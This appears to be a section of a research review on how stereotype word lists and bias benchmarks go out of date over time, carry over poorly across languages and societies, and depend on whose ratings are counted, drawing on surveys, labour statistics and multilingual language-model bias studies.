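A list of group stereotypes, such as StereoSet's items or WinoBias's occupation labels, records beliefs about groups, so it becomes wrong when those beliefs change. A word-score list rates only words. If people come to think better of a group, they describe it in different words, and a program that looks up those words will register the change.

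| What changes | Example | Word-score list | List of group stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a word conveys | "Stolid" went from mildly favourable to about neutral | Wrong score | Belief may still hold, but its wording may mislead |
| How people see a group | Most Americans stopped thinking that one sex is more intelligent | Still right | Wrong |
| Which groups and words people use | New slang, or a new name for a group | Incomplete | Incomplete |

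Some word lists also score the names of groups, such as "doctor" and "epidemiologist" in Mohammad's list. These scores could become outdated if people's opinions of the groups changed, even if the words kept their meanings.

### Most adjectives have kept their scores

For *Stereotyping by Omission*, Bergsieker, Leslie and colleagues (2012) collected new ratings of how favourable 84 adjectives are, on a scale from −2 to 2. The averages from 2000 and 2007 correlated at .95 with ratings from 1967. The formula √(1 − r²) shows how far the new scores scatter around the values that the old ones predict:

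√(1 − .95²) = .31 standard deviations

The 2000 and 2007 ratings correlated at .98, which gives a scatter of .20 over only seven years. Much of the .31 scatter is therefore probably noise rather than a change in the language.

A few words with scores near zero changed sign. "Stolid" scored 0.32 in 1967 and −0.08 in the later ratings, so a two-way label would have changed from positive to negative. A rule with a neutral band from −0.5 to 0.5 would have labelled it neutral both times.

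Chandler (2018), in *Likeableness and meaningfulness ratings of 555 (+487) person-descriptive words*, repeated a larger set of ratings from 1968. The old and new scores were again highly correlated, but they differed significantly for a large proportion of the words. These results are compatible because words with very high or very low scores largely determine such correlations, and a significant difference can be small. Both studies measured how favourable or likeable words are, so they are only indirect evidence about warmth and competence scores.

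### Seventy-five years of Princeton students

Beliefs about groups have changed much more. In 1932, the psychologists Katz and Braly gave 100 Princeton students a list of 84 adjectives and asked which five were most typical of each of ten ethnic and national groups. Other researchers repeated the exercise with 333 students in 1950 and 150 in 1967, and Bergsieker and colleagues repeated it with 135 students in 2000 and 2007.

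Nine experts on stereotyping sorted the adjectives into warmth, competence or neither, and a panel of students checked their decisions. A group's warmth score is the average favourability of the warmth words among its most-chosen adjectives, or zero if there are none. The competence score is calculated the same way. The table shows some of the results.

| Group and dimension | 1932 | 1950 | 1967 | 2000–2007 |
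|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans, competence | −1.27 | −1.23 | −1.12 | 0.00 |
| Jews, warmth | −0.79 | −0.88 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Jews, competence | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Japanese, warmth | −0.58 | −1.06 | 1.18 | 0.08 |
| English, competence | 1.29 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| Americans, competence | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.26 | 0.02 |

Negative beliefs faded to neutral rather than reversing. Positive beliefs mostly lasted, with exceptions such as the students' view of Americans. The warmth score for the Japanese rose by more than two points between 1950, soon after the war, and 1967, so a label can go out of date in less than twenty years.

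The students also agreed less with each other. In 1932, about five adjectives made up half of all the choices for African Americans, compared with about 14 in the latest survey. An even spread over the list would have required 42 adjectives to reach half. For Turks, it took 26, and 22% of students chose no adjectives. If a stereotype is a widely shared belief, these students hardly had a stereotype of Turks for a list to record.

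The earlier samples were all male and mostly white, but the trends in favourability were the same when the researchers used only the 42 white men in the latest sample.

It is less clear whether the students stopped holding the negative beliefs or only stopped reporting them. In a separate experiment, Bergsieker and colleagues asked people to describe a fictional student who was intelligent but unkind. Participants left out the unkindness more often when writing for acquaintances than for themselves, mainly because they worried about how they would come across. The researchers think a similar concern explains part of the change since 1932, and accept that the amount of real change is hard to measure. A bias test that relies on recent surveys could therefore miss beliefs that people still hold.

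All the students came from one elite university. They could choose only from adjectives selected in the 1930s, so the surveys could not pick up traits that people began to mention later. Gallagher (2021) has since updated the checklist for groups in America today.

### What national polls add

*Gender Stereotypes Have Changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2019) combined 16 nationally representative US polls from 1946 to 2018, covering 30,093 adults. Respondents said whether a trait was more true of women, more true of men or equally true of both. The researchers sorted the traits into communion (close to warmth, such as "compassionate"), agency (close to assertiveness, such as "ambitious") and competence (close to ability, such as "intelligent").

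Their main measure leaves out people who answered "equal":

p = chose women / (chose women + chose men)

They converted *p* to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fitted a line whose slope gives the change per year. The slope for competence was .025, so the odds of choosing women over men rose by a factor of e^(.025 × 72), or about six, over 72 years. The slope for communion was .037, so those odds rose about fourteenfold. Agency showed no significant trend, and people continued to attribute it more to men.

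Among people who saw a difference in intelligence between the sexes, the share who thought women were more intelligent rose from 34% in 1946 to 65% in 2018. But few people still saw a difference by 2018. According to the University of Bern's *Intercultural knowledge*, a summary of the study, 9% of people that year thought women were more intelligent and 5% thought men were. The share who considered the sexes equally competent rose from 25% in 1946 to 70% in 2018.

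The competence trend held up in all the researchers' checks, including controls for how likeable each trait was. The rise in communion is less certain, because it was no longer significant after they controlled for polling method, which had moved from face-to-face interviews to telephone calls and then online panels. The traits in the questions also changed, from handling people well, politeness and unselfishness in 1946 to affection, compassion, sensitivity and emotion in 2018. This may explain some of the increase in the share of respondents choosing women, from 54% to 97%.

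Change was also uneven over time. Without the 1946 data, the trend for intelligence disappears, because the balance between those choosing women and those choosing men was stable from 1989 to 2018. A label based on the 1946 balance would therefore have been wrong by 2018, but one based on the 1989 balance would not.

Researchers who merge ability and assertiveness into a single competence score can't describe these results with one label, because Americans have mostly stopped believing that men are more able but still see them as more assertive. Schuster and colleagues found that ten of twelve models link male names more closely with competence. This fits current US opinion only to the extent that "competence" means assertiveness.

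### Traces in old text

Polls and checklists cover few groups and few years. *Identifying and Predicting Stereotype Change in Large Language Corpora* (2023), by Tessa Charlesworth and colleagues, used word embeddings to follow 72 groups through English-language text from 1900 to 2015. According to Kellogg Insight's *How have social stereotypes changed over the last century*, the sources included Google Books and the archive of *The New York Times*. The researchers looked at which traits were closest to each group's name in each period, and how positive, warm and competent those traits were.

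The traits themselves changed by a moderate to large amount, while their underlying warmth, competence and positivity stayed more stable. Charlesworth interprets this as old messages persisting beneath apparent progress. But some of the stability may reflect writing habits rather than what readers believed.

The study's online supplement describes how the researchers adjusted their warmth and competence scores to each period and dealt with changes in the meaning of group names. In books from 1900, for example, "gay" mostly meant "cheerful".

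If the finding is right, a record of how warm and competent people consider a group should stay accurate longer than a list of particular attributes like StereoSet's. Older labels may also remain useful for testing language models, because a model trained on decades of text could learn associations that people no longer report in surveys.

### Why beliefs follow work

Social role theory offers an explanation for why some beliefs change and others don't. People often see members of a group in particular jobs and other roles, and infer the group's character from what those roles require. If women do most of the childcare, for example, people conclude that women are caring. The theory predicts that a stereotype will change when the group moves into roles that call for different qualities, but not when the new roles call for the same ones.

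Koenig and Eagly (2014), in *Evidence for the Social Role Theory of Stereotype Content*, tested whether stereotypes of many social groups reflect the jobs their members typically hold. They asked 313 members of the public and two student samples which occupations members of each social group held unusually often. Where official employment figures were available, the answers were generally accurate. The researchers then collected separate ratings of the groups and of the occupations. The traits people saw in a group closely followed the traits they saw in its typical jobs.

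In a final experiment, participants read that a group would do different work in future. They based their predictions of its future stereotype more on the new jobs than on the group's current image. This shows how people expect stereotypes to change, which is weaker evidence than observing the change itself.

The theory fits the polls fairly well. Women's participation in the US labour force rose from 32% in 1950 to 57% in 2018, and women now earn more degrees than men, which could explain the gain in perceived competence. Eagly and colleagues argue that perceived agency did not rise as well because women often entered jobs that need social skills, or the more communal branches of law and management. They also see their results as evidence against the idea, central to the Stereotype Content Model, that people necessarily consider lower-status groups less competent.

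Some groups have no typical job for people to observe. Participants did not agree on one for atheists, Muslims or vegetarians, so the theory is less useful for predicting when labels for these groups will go out of date.

### An old employment table

Social role theory also partly supports labels based on employment figures. Koenig and Eagly cite an earlier study in which people's estimates of the sex ratio in 80 occupations correlated at .93 with the real ratios. But a high correlation means only that people rank occupations well. Eagly and colleagues cite evidence that people underestimate how segregated occupations are by sex, so their beliefs may not match the figures near the 50% line that WinoBias uses.

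Zhao and colleagues used statistics from 2017, when 52% of editors were women, which put the occupation just on the female side. The share was 63.2% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*.

The label stays the same, but the margin has grown from 2 points to 13. If the share had fallen by the same amount, to about 41%, every sentence about an editor would have needed the opposite label. The label for salespersons, whose share was 48% in the old table, would switch if that share rose by just over two points.

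The increase for editors is approximate because the occupation is small, with about 113,000 workers, and its share is likely to vary from one survey to the next. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also warns that its 2025 averages are not strictly comparable with those of other years because a government shutdown prevented it from collecting data in October, although one missing month is unlikely to explain an 11-point rise.

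Many other labels are still correct by the 50% rule. In 2025, women made up 20.3% of software developers, 42.9% of lawyers and 84.9% of librarians, all on the same side of 50% as in WinoBias. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *Jobs by gender* found large shifts in some occupations and almost none in others over fifty years of US data.

Updating the table also requires some judgement. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) matched the 40 WinoBias occupations to official figures for 2023 by hand, because the two sets of job titles don't correspond exactly. Accountants and auditors, for example, are separate occupations in WinoBias but are combined in the official figures. "Laborer" was so vague that the researchers used all jobs involving significant manual labour. Another team could reasonably choose differently and get a different share.

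### Dating and re-rating the lists

Defenders of fixed lists can reply that a list's age is a manageable problem, because researchers can put a date on the list and rate it again. This has worked for the likeability ratings from 1968. Psychologists produced new sets in 2002 and 2018, and anyone can compare them.

The main stereotype lists do not yet have a comparable history. The 2021 Nicolas dictionaries apparently have no re-rated edition, and they have no original crowd ratings to repeat. Mohammad's trust and sociability ratings date only from 2025, and the announced 2026 version does not appear to re-rate existing words.

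This is not yet a serious fault for ordinary adjectives, because their favourability changed little between 1967 and 2007. Slang and group names probably need checking sooner. A full repeat of Mohammad's work would take about half a million ratings, but a sample of 500 words with eight ratings each would need only 4,000. The sample could include words near the cut-offs, where a small change alters the label, and a random selection to show how much ratings have changed across the whole list.

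To correct a list of group stereotypes, its makers would have to ask people about the groups again instead of re-rating words. The swing in Princeton students' views of the Japanese suggests doing this soon after a war or another event that changes how people see a group.

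## Do the labels carry over to other languages and societies?

The scores in a newly rated word list reflect the judgments of the speakers who rated it, so a researcher who translates the list for use elsewhere needs evidence that other speakers would give the same scores. Knowing that people in many countries judge each other by warmth and competence isn't enough, because people in two societies can both care whether a group is well-intentioned and still disagree about which groups are and which words show it.

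### Warmth and competence around the world

Psychologists have applied the Stereotype Content Model in many countries. Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues (2022), in *Warmth and competence perceptions of key protagonists are associated with containment measures*, surveyed 12,553 people in 35 countries on six continents during the COVID-19 pandemic. Respondents rated the warmth and competence of heads of state, physicians, protest movements and others. These ratings were associated with respondents' willingness to support or oppose the people and groups they rated, the precautions respondents took and whether they got vaccinated.

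This is good evidence that the two dimensions matter well beyond the United States, but weaker evidence that they come first to people's minds everywhere, because the researchers supplied the adjectives. The ratings also differed significantly between countries, which counts against using one set of scores for all of them. SeeGULL is further evidence against doing so, because it contains nationality stereotypes that raters in one region recognised and raters in another did not.

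### Do the scales measure the same thing?

Comparing averages between groups or countries requires measurement invariance, the property that a scale measures the same thing in the same way in each of them. Researchers test it with a model of how people answer each item, such as "honest":

rating = intercept + loading × warmth + error

The loading shows how strongly the item reflects warmth. The intercept is the rating the item would get at a warmth of zero. Researchers first test whether the same items belong together in every country, then whether their loadings match, and then whether their intercepts match. Equal loadings let them compare how warmth relates to other things, such as willingness to help, but comparing averages also requires equal intercepts.

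In an invented example, people in two countries consider physicians equally warm, at 3, and "honest" has a loading of 0.8 in both. People in one country use the word more sparingly, so its intercept is 0.5 there and 1 in the other. The average ratings are 0.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.9 and 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4. Someone who compared them would report a half-point difference in warmth that doesn't exist. That error is larger than the 0.2 points that separated two groups with different labels in the US survey described earlier.

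Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the Structural Validity of Stereotype Content Scales*, ran these tests on data from 66 publications. They compared the rated groups within each dataset but did not compare countries. The table counts a group once for each dataset it appears in.

| | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 78 | 29 |
| Participants | 20,819 | 10,854 |
| Groups or people rated | 586 | 507 |
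| Ratings fitted the two dimensions | 204 (35%) | 178 (35%) |
| Averages also comparable with another group's | 67 (11%) | 58 (11%) |

The scales were consistent, with average reliabilities between .81 and .85. But for about two-thirds of the groups, the items did not sort into warmth and competence as they should under the theory. Comparisons of average scores are therefore often doubtful even when all respondents speak the same language.

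The 11% figure is low partly because it counts every group that had already failed the earlier test. Of the 349 groups the researchers could test for comparable averages, 125 (36%) passed. Many samples were also small for this kind of analysis, which can make a model fit badly. Friehs and colleagues blame the way psychologists built the scales, including in their own earlier work, more than the theory. Word lists partly share this problem because their seed words come from the same literature and researchers validate the lists against the same kind of ratings.

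*Comparing Social Perceptions of Culturally Emic Protagonists Using the Stereotype Content Model* (Schemmerling, Friehs and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings by 2,901 people, mainly students, from eight of the 35 countries. The respondents had rated their head of state, physicians and the protest movement against COVID measures on six warmth adjectives and six competence adjectives, which translators had adapted from English. The table shows for how many of these three targets the averages could be compared between countries, allowing some items to differ.

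| Countries | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom and United States | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Spain and Argentina | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Portugal and Brazil | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Spain and Portugal | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Argentina and Brazil | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All eight, including Germany and Switzerland | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Schemmerling and colleagues conclude that warmth means much the same in all eight countries, but that comparing average scores across all of them would be biased. Competence was much harder to compare. Of the 57 competence analyses they ran on different combinations of countries, 25 failed at the first step, so they could not test whether "competence" meant the same thing across those countries. They can't say whether the failures have a cultural or a technical cause.

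A shared language did not guarantee comparable scores. Portugal and Brazil did poorly on the tests of comparability, while Argentina and Brazil passed all of them despite their different languages. A Portuguese word list made in Lisbon might therefore need checking before it is used in São Paulo. But each country has a different head of state, so some of these results may reflect differences between the politicians rather than problems with the scales.

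The test was also too lenient to validate a translated word list. The researchers matched items across countries by how strongly they reflected the dimension, not by wording, so the best warmth item could be "honest" in one country and "likable" in another. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that an English adjective and its translation reflect the dimension equally strongly.

### Copying a score into another language

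Machine-translating a word list gives each translated word the number assigned to the English original. The program has no surrounding sentence to show which meaning is intended, so its translation reflects only one, and nobody asks speakers of the other language what the translated word suggests to them.

Schemmerling and colleagues point out that "blue" can mean sad in English, while German "blau" can mean drunk and a Russian word for blue can mean gay. Suppose that an English list scores "blue" at −1 for sociability because sad people seem withdrawn, and that the Russian and German translations of the list keep this score. A program using the Russian list would then lower the sociability score of any post that uses the word to describe a gay man, even if the post calls him charming. The German list would apply the −1 to drunk people, whom the English raters did not assess.

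Grammatical gender causes another kind of error. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues, 2023) uses the sentence "I am emotional", which a Slovak man would translate as "Som emotívny" and a Slovak woman as "Som emotívna". A translated list that contains only the masculine form, the usual one in dictionaries, would match the man's sentence but not the woman's. If the word has a negative competence score, men would appear less competent only because the list contains their form of the word. Software that reduces words to their dictionary form can fix this, but it can't show whether "emotívny" sounds as warm or as helpless to Slovaks as "emotional" does to English speakers.

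Psychologists who adapt word lists often translate the words and then collect new ratings. *Affective norms for 1,586 polish words (ANPW)* (Imbir, 2014) started from an English list of emotion words but used scores from 1,670 Polish students. *Nencki Affective Word List (NAWL)* (Riegel, Wierzba et al., 2015) similarly adapted a German list into 2,902 Polish words. *SocioLex-CZ* contains ratings of Czech words and images by 1,709 people on dimensions that include gender, age and political alignment.

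### Warmth and competence rated in Polish

Polish now also has a list for warmth and competence. Żuk, Chęciński and colleagues (2026), in *Relations of social cognition with affective states*, had 948 native speakers rate 2,650 Polish words from 0 to 100. Each person rated 106 words on both dimensions, which gave about 29 ratings per word for warmth and 28 for competence. Mohammad's English list is ten times longer, but it has fewer ratings per word, and its competence scores come from an older list for dominance.

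The reliability of the Polish averages was .95 for warmth and .93 for competence, close to the figures for the English list. Individual raters agreed much less. Solving the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of one rating gives

r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

On the Polish list, the estimated reliability of a single rater is .95 / (29.4 − 28.4 × .95), or about .4, for warmth and about .3 for competence. The same calculation for the English list gave roughly .8 for trust and .9 for sociability. Mohammad had dropped most emotionally neutral words from the English list and removed raters who missed control questions, whereas the Polish list includes words such as "sponge", which scored 54 for warmth and 50 for competence. The gap therefore doesn't show that Poles disagree more than Americans.

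The lists also define their scales differently. The Polish instructions described the warm end as "naive" and "impulsive" and the cold end as "careful" and "composed". Mohammad's trust questionnaire defined the high end by qualities such as honesty and reliability. A careful person could therefore seem cold on one list and trustworthy on the other even if Polish and English speakers did not differ. Researchers should check what each list's raters were told to look for before attributing a gap between two lists to culture or translation.

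The Polish ratings may not represent Polish speakers generally, because all the raters were psychology students and 774 of them were women. The warmth ratings also correlated at .81 with how positive the words are, so the two share about two-thirds of their variance. Nicolas and colleagues found a similar overlap in English.

Żuk and colleagues set out to study emotion, but their data could also be used to check translations. A researcher could machine-translate an English list into Polish, find the words it shares with their list and count how often the high, neutral and low labels agree. The words whose labels differ would be more informative than the overall correlation.

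### One set of stereotypes in thirty languages

Most tests of language models also began in English, so they raise the same issues as word lists. Pikuliak and colleagues built the GEST dataset for English and nine Slavic languages. Instead of starting from a word list, they worked with five gender experts to define 16 stereotypes, such as "women are beautiful" and "men are leaders". Professional translators then wrote sentences for each stereotype, and the team kept 3,565. Every sentence is gender-neutral in English but needs a masculine or feminine form in Slovak, so a translation system's choice of form shows which gender it associates with the statement.

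In all 32 combinations of translation system and language, the system chose the masculine form more often for male stereotypes than for female ones. These results date from 2023, but the design remains useful because it measures stereotyping through grammatical gender, which complicates word lists.

*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski et al., 2025) extended the test to 30 European languages by machine translation. A program put each English sentence after "The man said" and again after "The woman said", then translated both versions. If the translations of the sentence itself differed by one or two letters in a single word, they became a gendered pair, as with Italian "arreso" and "arresa" ("gave up"). If they were identical, the sentence counted as neutral, and the test compared versions that ended in phrases such as "he said" and "she said". A quality filter removed poor translations.

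Professional translators checked 100 sentences per language. They rated the translations 90.8 out of 100 on average and agreed with 95.9% of the gender labels, although the results for Maltese were noticeably worse.

For each of 24 models, the researchers then divided its average preference for masculine forms in male stereotypes by the same average for female stereotypes. A result above 1 indicates stereotyping, and the averages across languages were above 1 even for the smallest models. Thirteen of the 16 stereotypes appeared consistently. The models linked women most strongly with being beautiful, empathetic and neat, and men with being leaders, strong, tough and professional. Larger models generally showed stronger stereotypes.

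The translators checked the language of the sentences, not whether people in their countries believe the stereotypes, so this doesn't prove that Europeans share them. Testing the same 16 stereotypes everywhere also can't reveal others that exist in only one country. Rowe and colleagues warn that their stereotypes may reflect Anglophone norms and leave out local ones, and they caution against applying the results to places outside Europe where people speak the same languages. The results hint at local variation even within the 16. The models linked weakness with women in Slovenian but not in most other languages, and linked childishness with women in Czech, although GEST lists it as a male stereotype. A survey would be needed to show whether Slovenes and Czechs make the same associations.

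*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, using a personality questionnaire in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese and human answers from 48 countries. One model built mainly for English showed five times the local human level of gender stereotyping when prompted in Korean. Translation also changed which attributes the models tied to gender, sometimes while the overall score looked normal, so an auditor who translated a list and checked only the total could miss the change.

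### Stories in ten languages

Instead of translating stereotypes, researchers can let models write freely and see which stereotypes appear. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 models in ten languages, including English, Dutch, Hindi and Arabic. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and a situation, such as a job interview. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand. Other models then recorded the character's remaining attributes.

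The researchers looked for combinations that occurred more often than expected, using a measure called lift:

lift = share of characters with attribute B among those with attribute A / share with B among all characters

If 10% of all characters worked in finance but 30% of Jewish characters did, for example, the lift would be 3. The researchers kept the 1,580 statistically significant associations, across all models and languages, that had a lift of at least 2. They asked 247 people to rate whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype. Every model produced at least 20 associations that raters considered harmful, and 12 of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with financial work. Warmth and competence scores don't capture this belief.

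About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. The link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages tied to developing countries. English stories often portrayed Latin American immigrants as less educated. Other associations, such as the link between administrative work and women, appeared in all ten languages. An English test would therefore detect some of the harmful associations found in other languages but miss many of them.

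All the raters lived in the United Kingdom, and about 90% of them were white. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a single country because raters from many countries would have disagreed more. They accept that these raters may not recognise stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere, so they describe their counts as lower bounds. The counts could also be too high, since raters in the UK may object to an association that people in the country concerned consider harmless. The associations don't depend on the raters, so other researchers could have people in each country judge them again.

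### When names look like culture

A model may write differently in each language without having learned what people in each society believe. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. The models completed short sentences and wrote stories and news reports about 18 occupations. The researchers extracted cultural markers, such as "Monsieur Léon", "croissant" or "Thanksgiving", from the stories and reports, and had another model rate each marker's relevance to each of the three settings.

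In every language, the markers scored highest on average for the setting linked to that language, which looks like cultural knowledge. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to guess each marker's language, and removed clues one at a time.

| Version of the marker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original wording | .991 |
| Translated into English | .721 |
| Translated, with names masked | .558 |
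| Guessing at random | .333 |

Most of the classifier's advantage over guessing came from wording and names. Some of it remained after both were removed, so the differences were not wholly superficial. But a story about "Monsieur Léon" may express the same beliefs about lawyers as one about "Ms. Brown". The test also covers little of the material, since fewer than 7% of the stories and reports contained a marker that the researchers could use.

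Feng and colleagues also tested how well a classifier could tell whether the main character was male or female after they deleted names and words such as "she". On a scale where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score for stories fell from .999 to .634 in English and from .994 to .674 in Chinese. In French it barely changed, from .998 to .994, because adjectives and other words still agree with the character's gender.

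Methods that place whole sentences on warmth and competence axes may hide the group being described in English but not in other languages. Fraser and colleagues replaced each occupation's name with "these people", but in French the adjectives in the rest of the sentence could still reveal whether the people were women.

The amount of stereotyping also depended on the task. In English, models made strongly stereotypical choices when completing a sentence from a fixed set of words, but showed almost no such pattern in news reports. In Chinese, the results for the different tasks overlapped. Testing only sentence completion would give a misleading picture of how the languages compare.

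### A dataset that records where people recognise a stereotype

*Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) describes SHADES, a dataset that Mitchell and colleagues released in 2025, as containing 728 short statements in 16 languages, with annotations showing in which of 37 regions people recognise each one as a stereotype. English word lists lack this information. Rowe and colleagues cite SHADES as an example of test material that local and native speakers can adapt to how their own societies express bias.

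A word list gives a word like "lazy" a single number, while SHADES stores whole statements about groups, along with the places where each statement is familiar. An evaluator can therefore test a model in Dutch using only statements that people in the Netherlands recognise.

People who speak a language may not belong to the group that a stereotype targets. A native speaker of Dutch, for example, may recognise a belief about Moroccan immigrants without knowing how it affects them. SHADES is therefore better evidence of where a belief is known than of whom it harms.

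Test formats designed for English can also discard some of this material. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) required statements that name the group before the attribute, with an attribute that stays the same when the group changes. "Working women can't be good mothers" fails because swapping in men would also require changing "mothers". Of the 304 stereotypes it counted in SHADES, 194 met the conditions in English, 186 in Russian, 166 in Spanish and 158 in Chinese.

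### Is a translated list better than no test?

Collecting material from native speakers takes time and money, and people already use language models in languages that have none. Rowe and colleagues therefore think faster methods are needed in the meantime. Their results partly support this, since even the poor Maltese translations were good enough to show gender stereotyping in Maltese.

A translated word list is most useful for finding problems. If a model prefers "he said" after sentences about leadership and "she said" after sentences about beauty, that finding holds even if the list leaves out many local stereotypes. A good result is much less informative, because the list may test only for stereotypes that matter in English. A company shouldn't use a translated list to show that its product is free of stereotypes in Hindi.

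Comparing two models in the same language is also fairly safe if translation errors affect both about equally. Comparing languages is riskier because a lower warmth score in Polish than in English could come from the model, the translations or how Polish speakers use warm words. The invariance studies give little reason to assume that such differences in word use don't affect the scores. Comparing groups within one language fails when an error affects only one group, as with the Russian word for blue.

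For some languages, the effort of collecting new ratings is a weak reason to skip them. The Polish questionnaire took about 35 minutes, so 948 people spent roughly 550 hours on it and produced a usable list for both dimensions. A team without the resources for this could have a few native speakers read the translated words, remove those whose main sense differs from the original, and rate a sample of the rest.

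Labels are hardest to carry over to languages with little digital text. *StereoTales* has no languages from sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia, because the researchers needed native speakers to translate by hand. Machine translation tends to be least accurate for languages with little text to learn from. Maltese, Irish and Galician were among the languages that lost the most sentences to the EuroGEST quality filter. Machine-translated lists are most tempting for languages in which their errors are hardest to detect, so a check by even a handful of speakers is worth more there than in German or Spanish.

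## Whose judgement should count, and is it wrong to leave it out?

Psychologists who use the Stereotype Content Model usually ask people for society's view of a group rather than their own. One question in *Who gets sicker and why?*, a study of how parents explain COVID-19 disparities to their children, reads, "As viewed by society, how sincere are members of this group?" Researchers use this wording because they want to measure shared beliefs and because they expect respondents to be franker about other people's prejudices than about their own.

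### Society's view and the rater's own

In *"Society thinks they are cold and/or incompetent, but I do not"*, Kotzur, Veit and colleagues (2020) tested whether the wording of the question affects how people rate social groups. In three experiments, with 301, 126 and 1,221 participants, people rated groups from either society's perspective or their own. Ratings from society's perspective were more negative, but only on a dimension where the group already had a poor image.

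Americans see elderly people as warm but not very competent, so if this pattern holds, the society question would lower their competence score but barely change their warmth score. A group with a good reputation on both dimensions would score about the same under either question. The finding rests on a reduced set of comparisons, because many of the possible comparisons did not meet the statistical preconditions for comparing averages.

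The effect is mainly on groups with a bad image, which fairness researchers study most. If one survey asked for society's view of welfare recipients in 2015 and another asked for personal views in 2025, the later survey would probably show a more favourable stereotype even if nobody had changed their mind.

Kotzur and colleagues propose collecting personal views and averaging them across a society. This fits the definition of a stereotype as a widely shared belief better than asking people what their society believes, because people can be wrong about what others believe. If everyone in a town assumes that the neighbours look down on immigrants, their answers about society will show a prejudice that few of them hold. But asking for personal views misses beliefs that people won't admit to, as may have happened with the Princeton students.

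Researchers can realistically ask people both for their own impressions and for their estimate of society's. In *Validating a brief measure of four facets of social evaluation*, Koch, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested a short scale for friendliness, morality, ability and assertiveness in five studies with 7,972 participants, who gave one or the other. A large gap between the two kinds of answer would suggest that people either overestimate a prejudice or are hiding it.

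The best question depends on what the label is for.

| What the researcher wants to know | Question for the raters |
|---|---|
| Does a model repeat beliefs that most people would recognise? | How does society see this group? |
| What do people themselves believe? | How do you see this group? |
| How does a text portray a group? | What does the author seem to think of the group? |
| Does a text demean the people it describes? | For members of the group: how do you take this? |

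A word-score list gives the same scores whichever of these questions we ask. The Nicolas dictionaries predicted society's view of groups with modest success, but we can infer little from that about whether members of a group would find a sentence demeaning.

### Nine raters and one sentence

Raters who answer the same question still disagree, and the researcher has to decide what to do with their answers. Suppose nine people rate how warm a sentence makes a religious minority sound, from −3 to 3. Five choose 0 and four choose −3. The mean is

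(5 × 0 + 4 × (−3)) / 9 = −12 / 9 = −1.33

although nobody gave a score near −1.33. The table applies three possible rules, using the two sets of cut-offs from Mohammad's paper.

| Rule | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 0 | Neutral |
| Mean, with −0.5 to 0.5 as neutral | −1.33 | Low |
| Mean, with −1.5 to 1.5 as neutral | −1.33 | Neutral |

Now suppose that the four people who chose −3 are the only members of the minority on the panel. They may have recognised an old insult that the other five took at face value. In that case, the label "neutral" leaves out the judgement of every panel member the sentence is about.

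Such a split is unlikely to happen by chance. If membership made no difference, the four low scores would come from exactly those four people with probability 1 in 126, since there are 126 ways to choose four people from nine. Among several thousand sentences with a five-to-four split, dozens would still line up this way by chance, so a researcher should look for a pattern across many sentences before drawing conclusions from one.

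The mean also depends on whom the researcher recruits. If every member of the minority answers −3 and everyone else answers 0, then

mean = −3 × (share of raters who belong to the minority)

If a minority makes up 5% of a population, the mean in a crowd that mirrors that population is −0.15, which is neutral under both sets of cut-offs. A panel of nine people drawn at random from the population would have no minority members 63% of the time (.95⁹ = .63).

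People inside a community sometimes read its language differently from outsiders. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a study in which community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. But they also warn against predicting a person's answers from their background. Demographic differences don't consistently explain how people rate sentiment or the similarity of words, and one study of offensive language found that moral values mattered more than culture or geography. Real members of a minority would rarely all answer −3, and one member can't speak for the rest.

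A five-to-four vote could also easily change. According to research that Xu and Jurgens cite, annotators are inconsistent about 25% of the time. At that rate, about two of the nine would answer differently on another day, and a single switch from 0 to −3 would reverse the majority.

### Weak and strong perspectivism

In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways to handle such a vote, weak and strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect many opinions on each item but still reduce them to one label, usually by a vote. Having experts discuss an item and agree on a label also counts as weak perspectivism.

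Strong perspectivists keep all the answers when they train or test a model. The simplest method is to copy an item once for each answer, so the nine-rater sentence would enter the training data five times as "neutral" and four times as "low". A model that learned this perfectly would give "neutral" a probability of 5/9, or 56%. If the model were trained only on the majority label, that probability would move towards 100%.

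The 56% still doesn't show who gave which answer. To keep that information, researchers need to record raters' characteristics and predict each group's response separately. Sirotkina (2026) did this for political images in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, using about 82,000 ratings from 5,575 US adults. The classifier predicts how viewers from different parties, genders and other groups will rate the same picture.

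Sirotkina considers weak perspectivism suitable for factual questions, such as whether a bill passed, and strong perspectivism for evaluative ones, such as the tone of a text. Averaging evaluative answers favours whichever group supplies most of the raters. Keeping every answer to a factual question can mean treating mistakes as valid perspectives.

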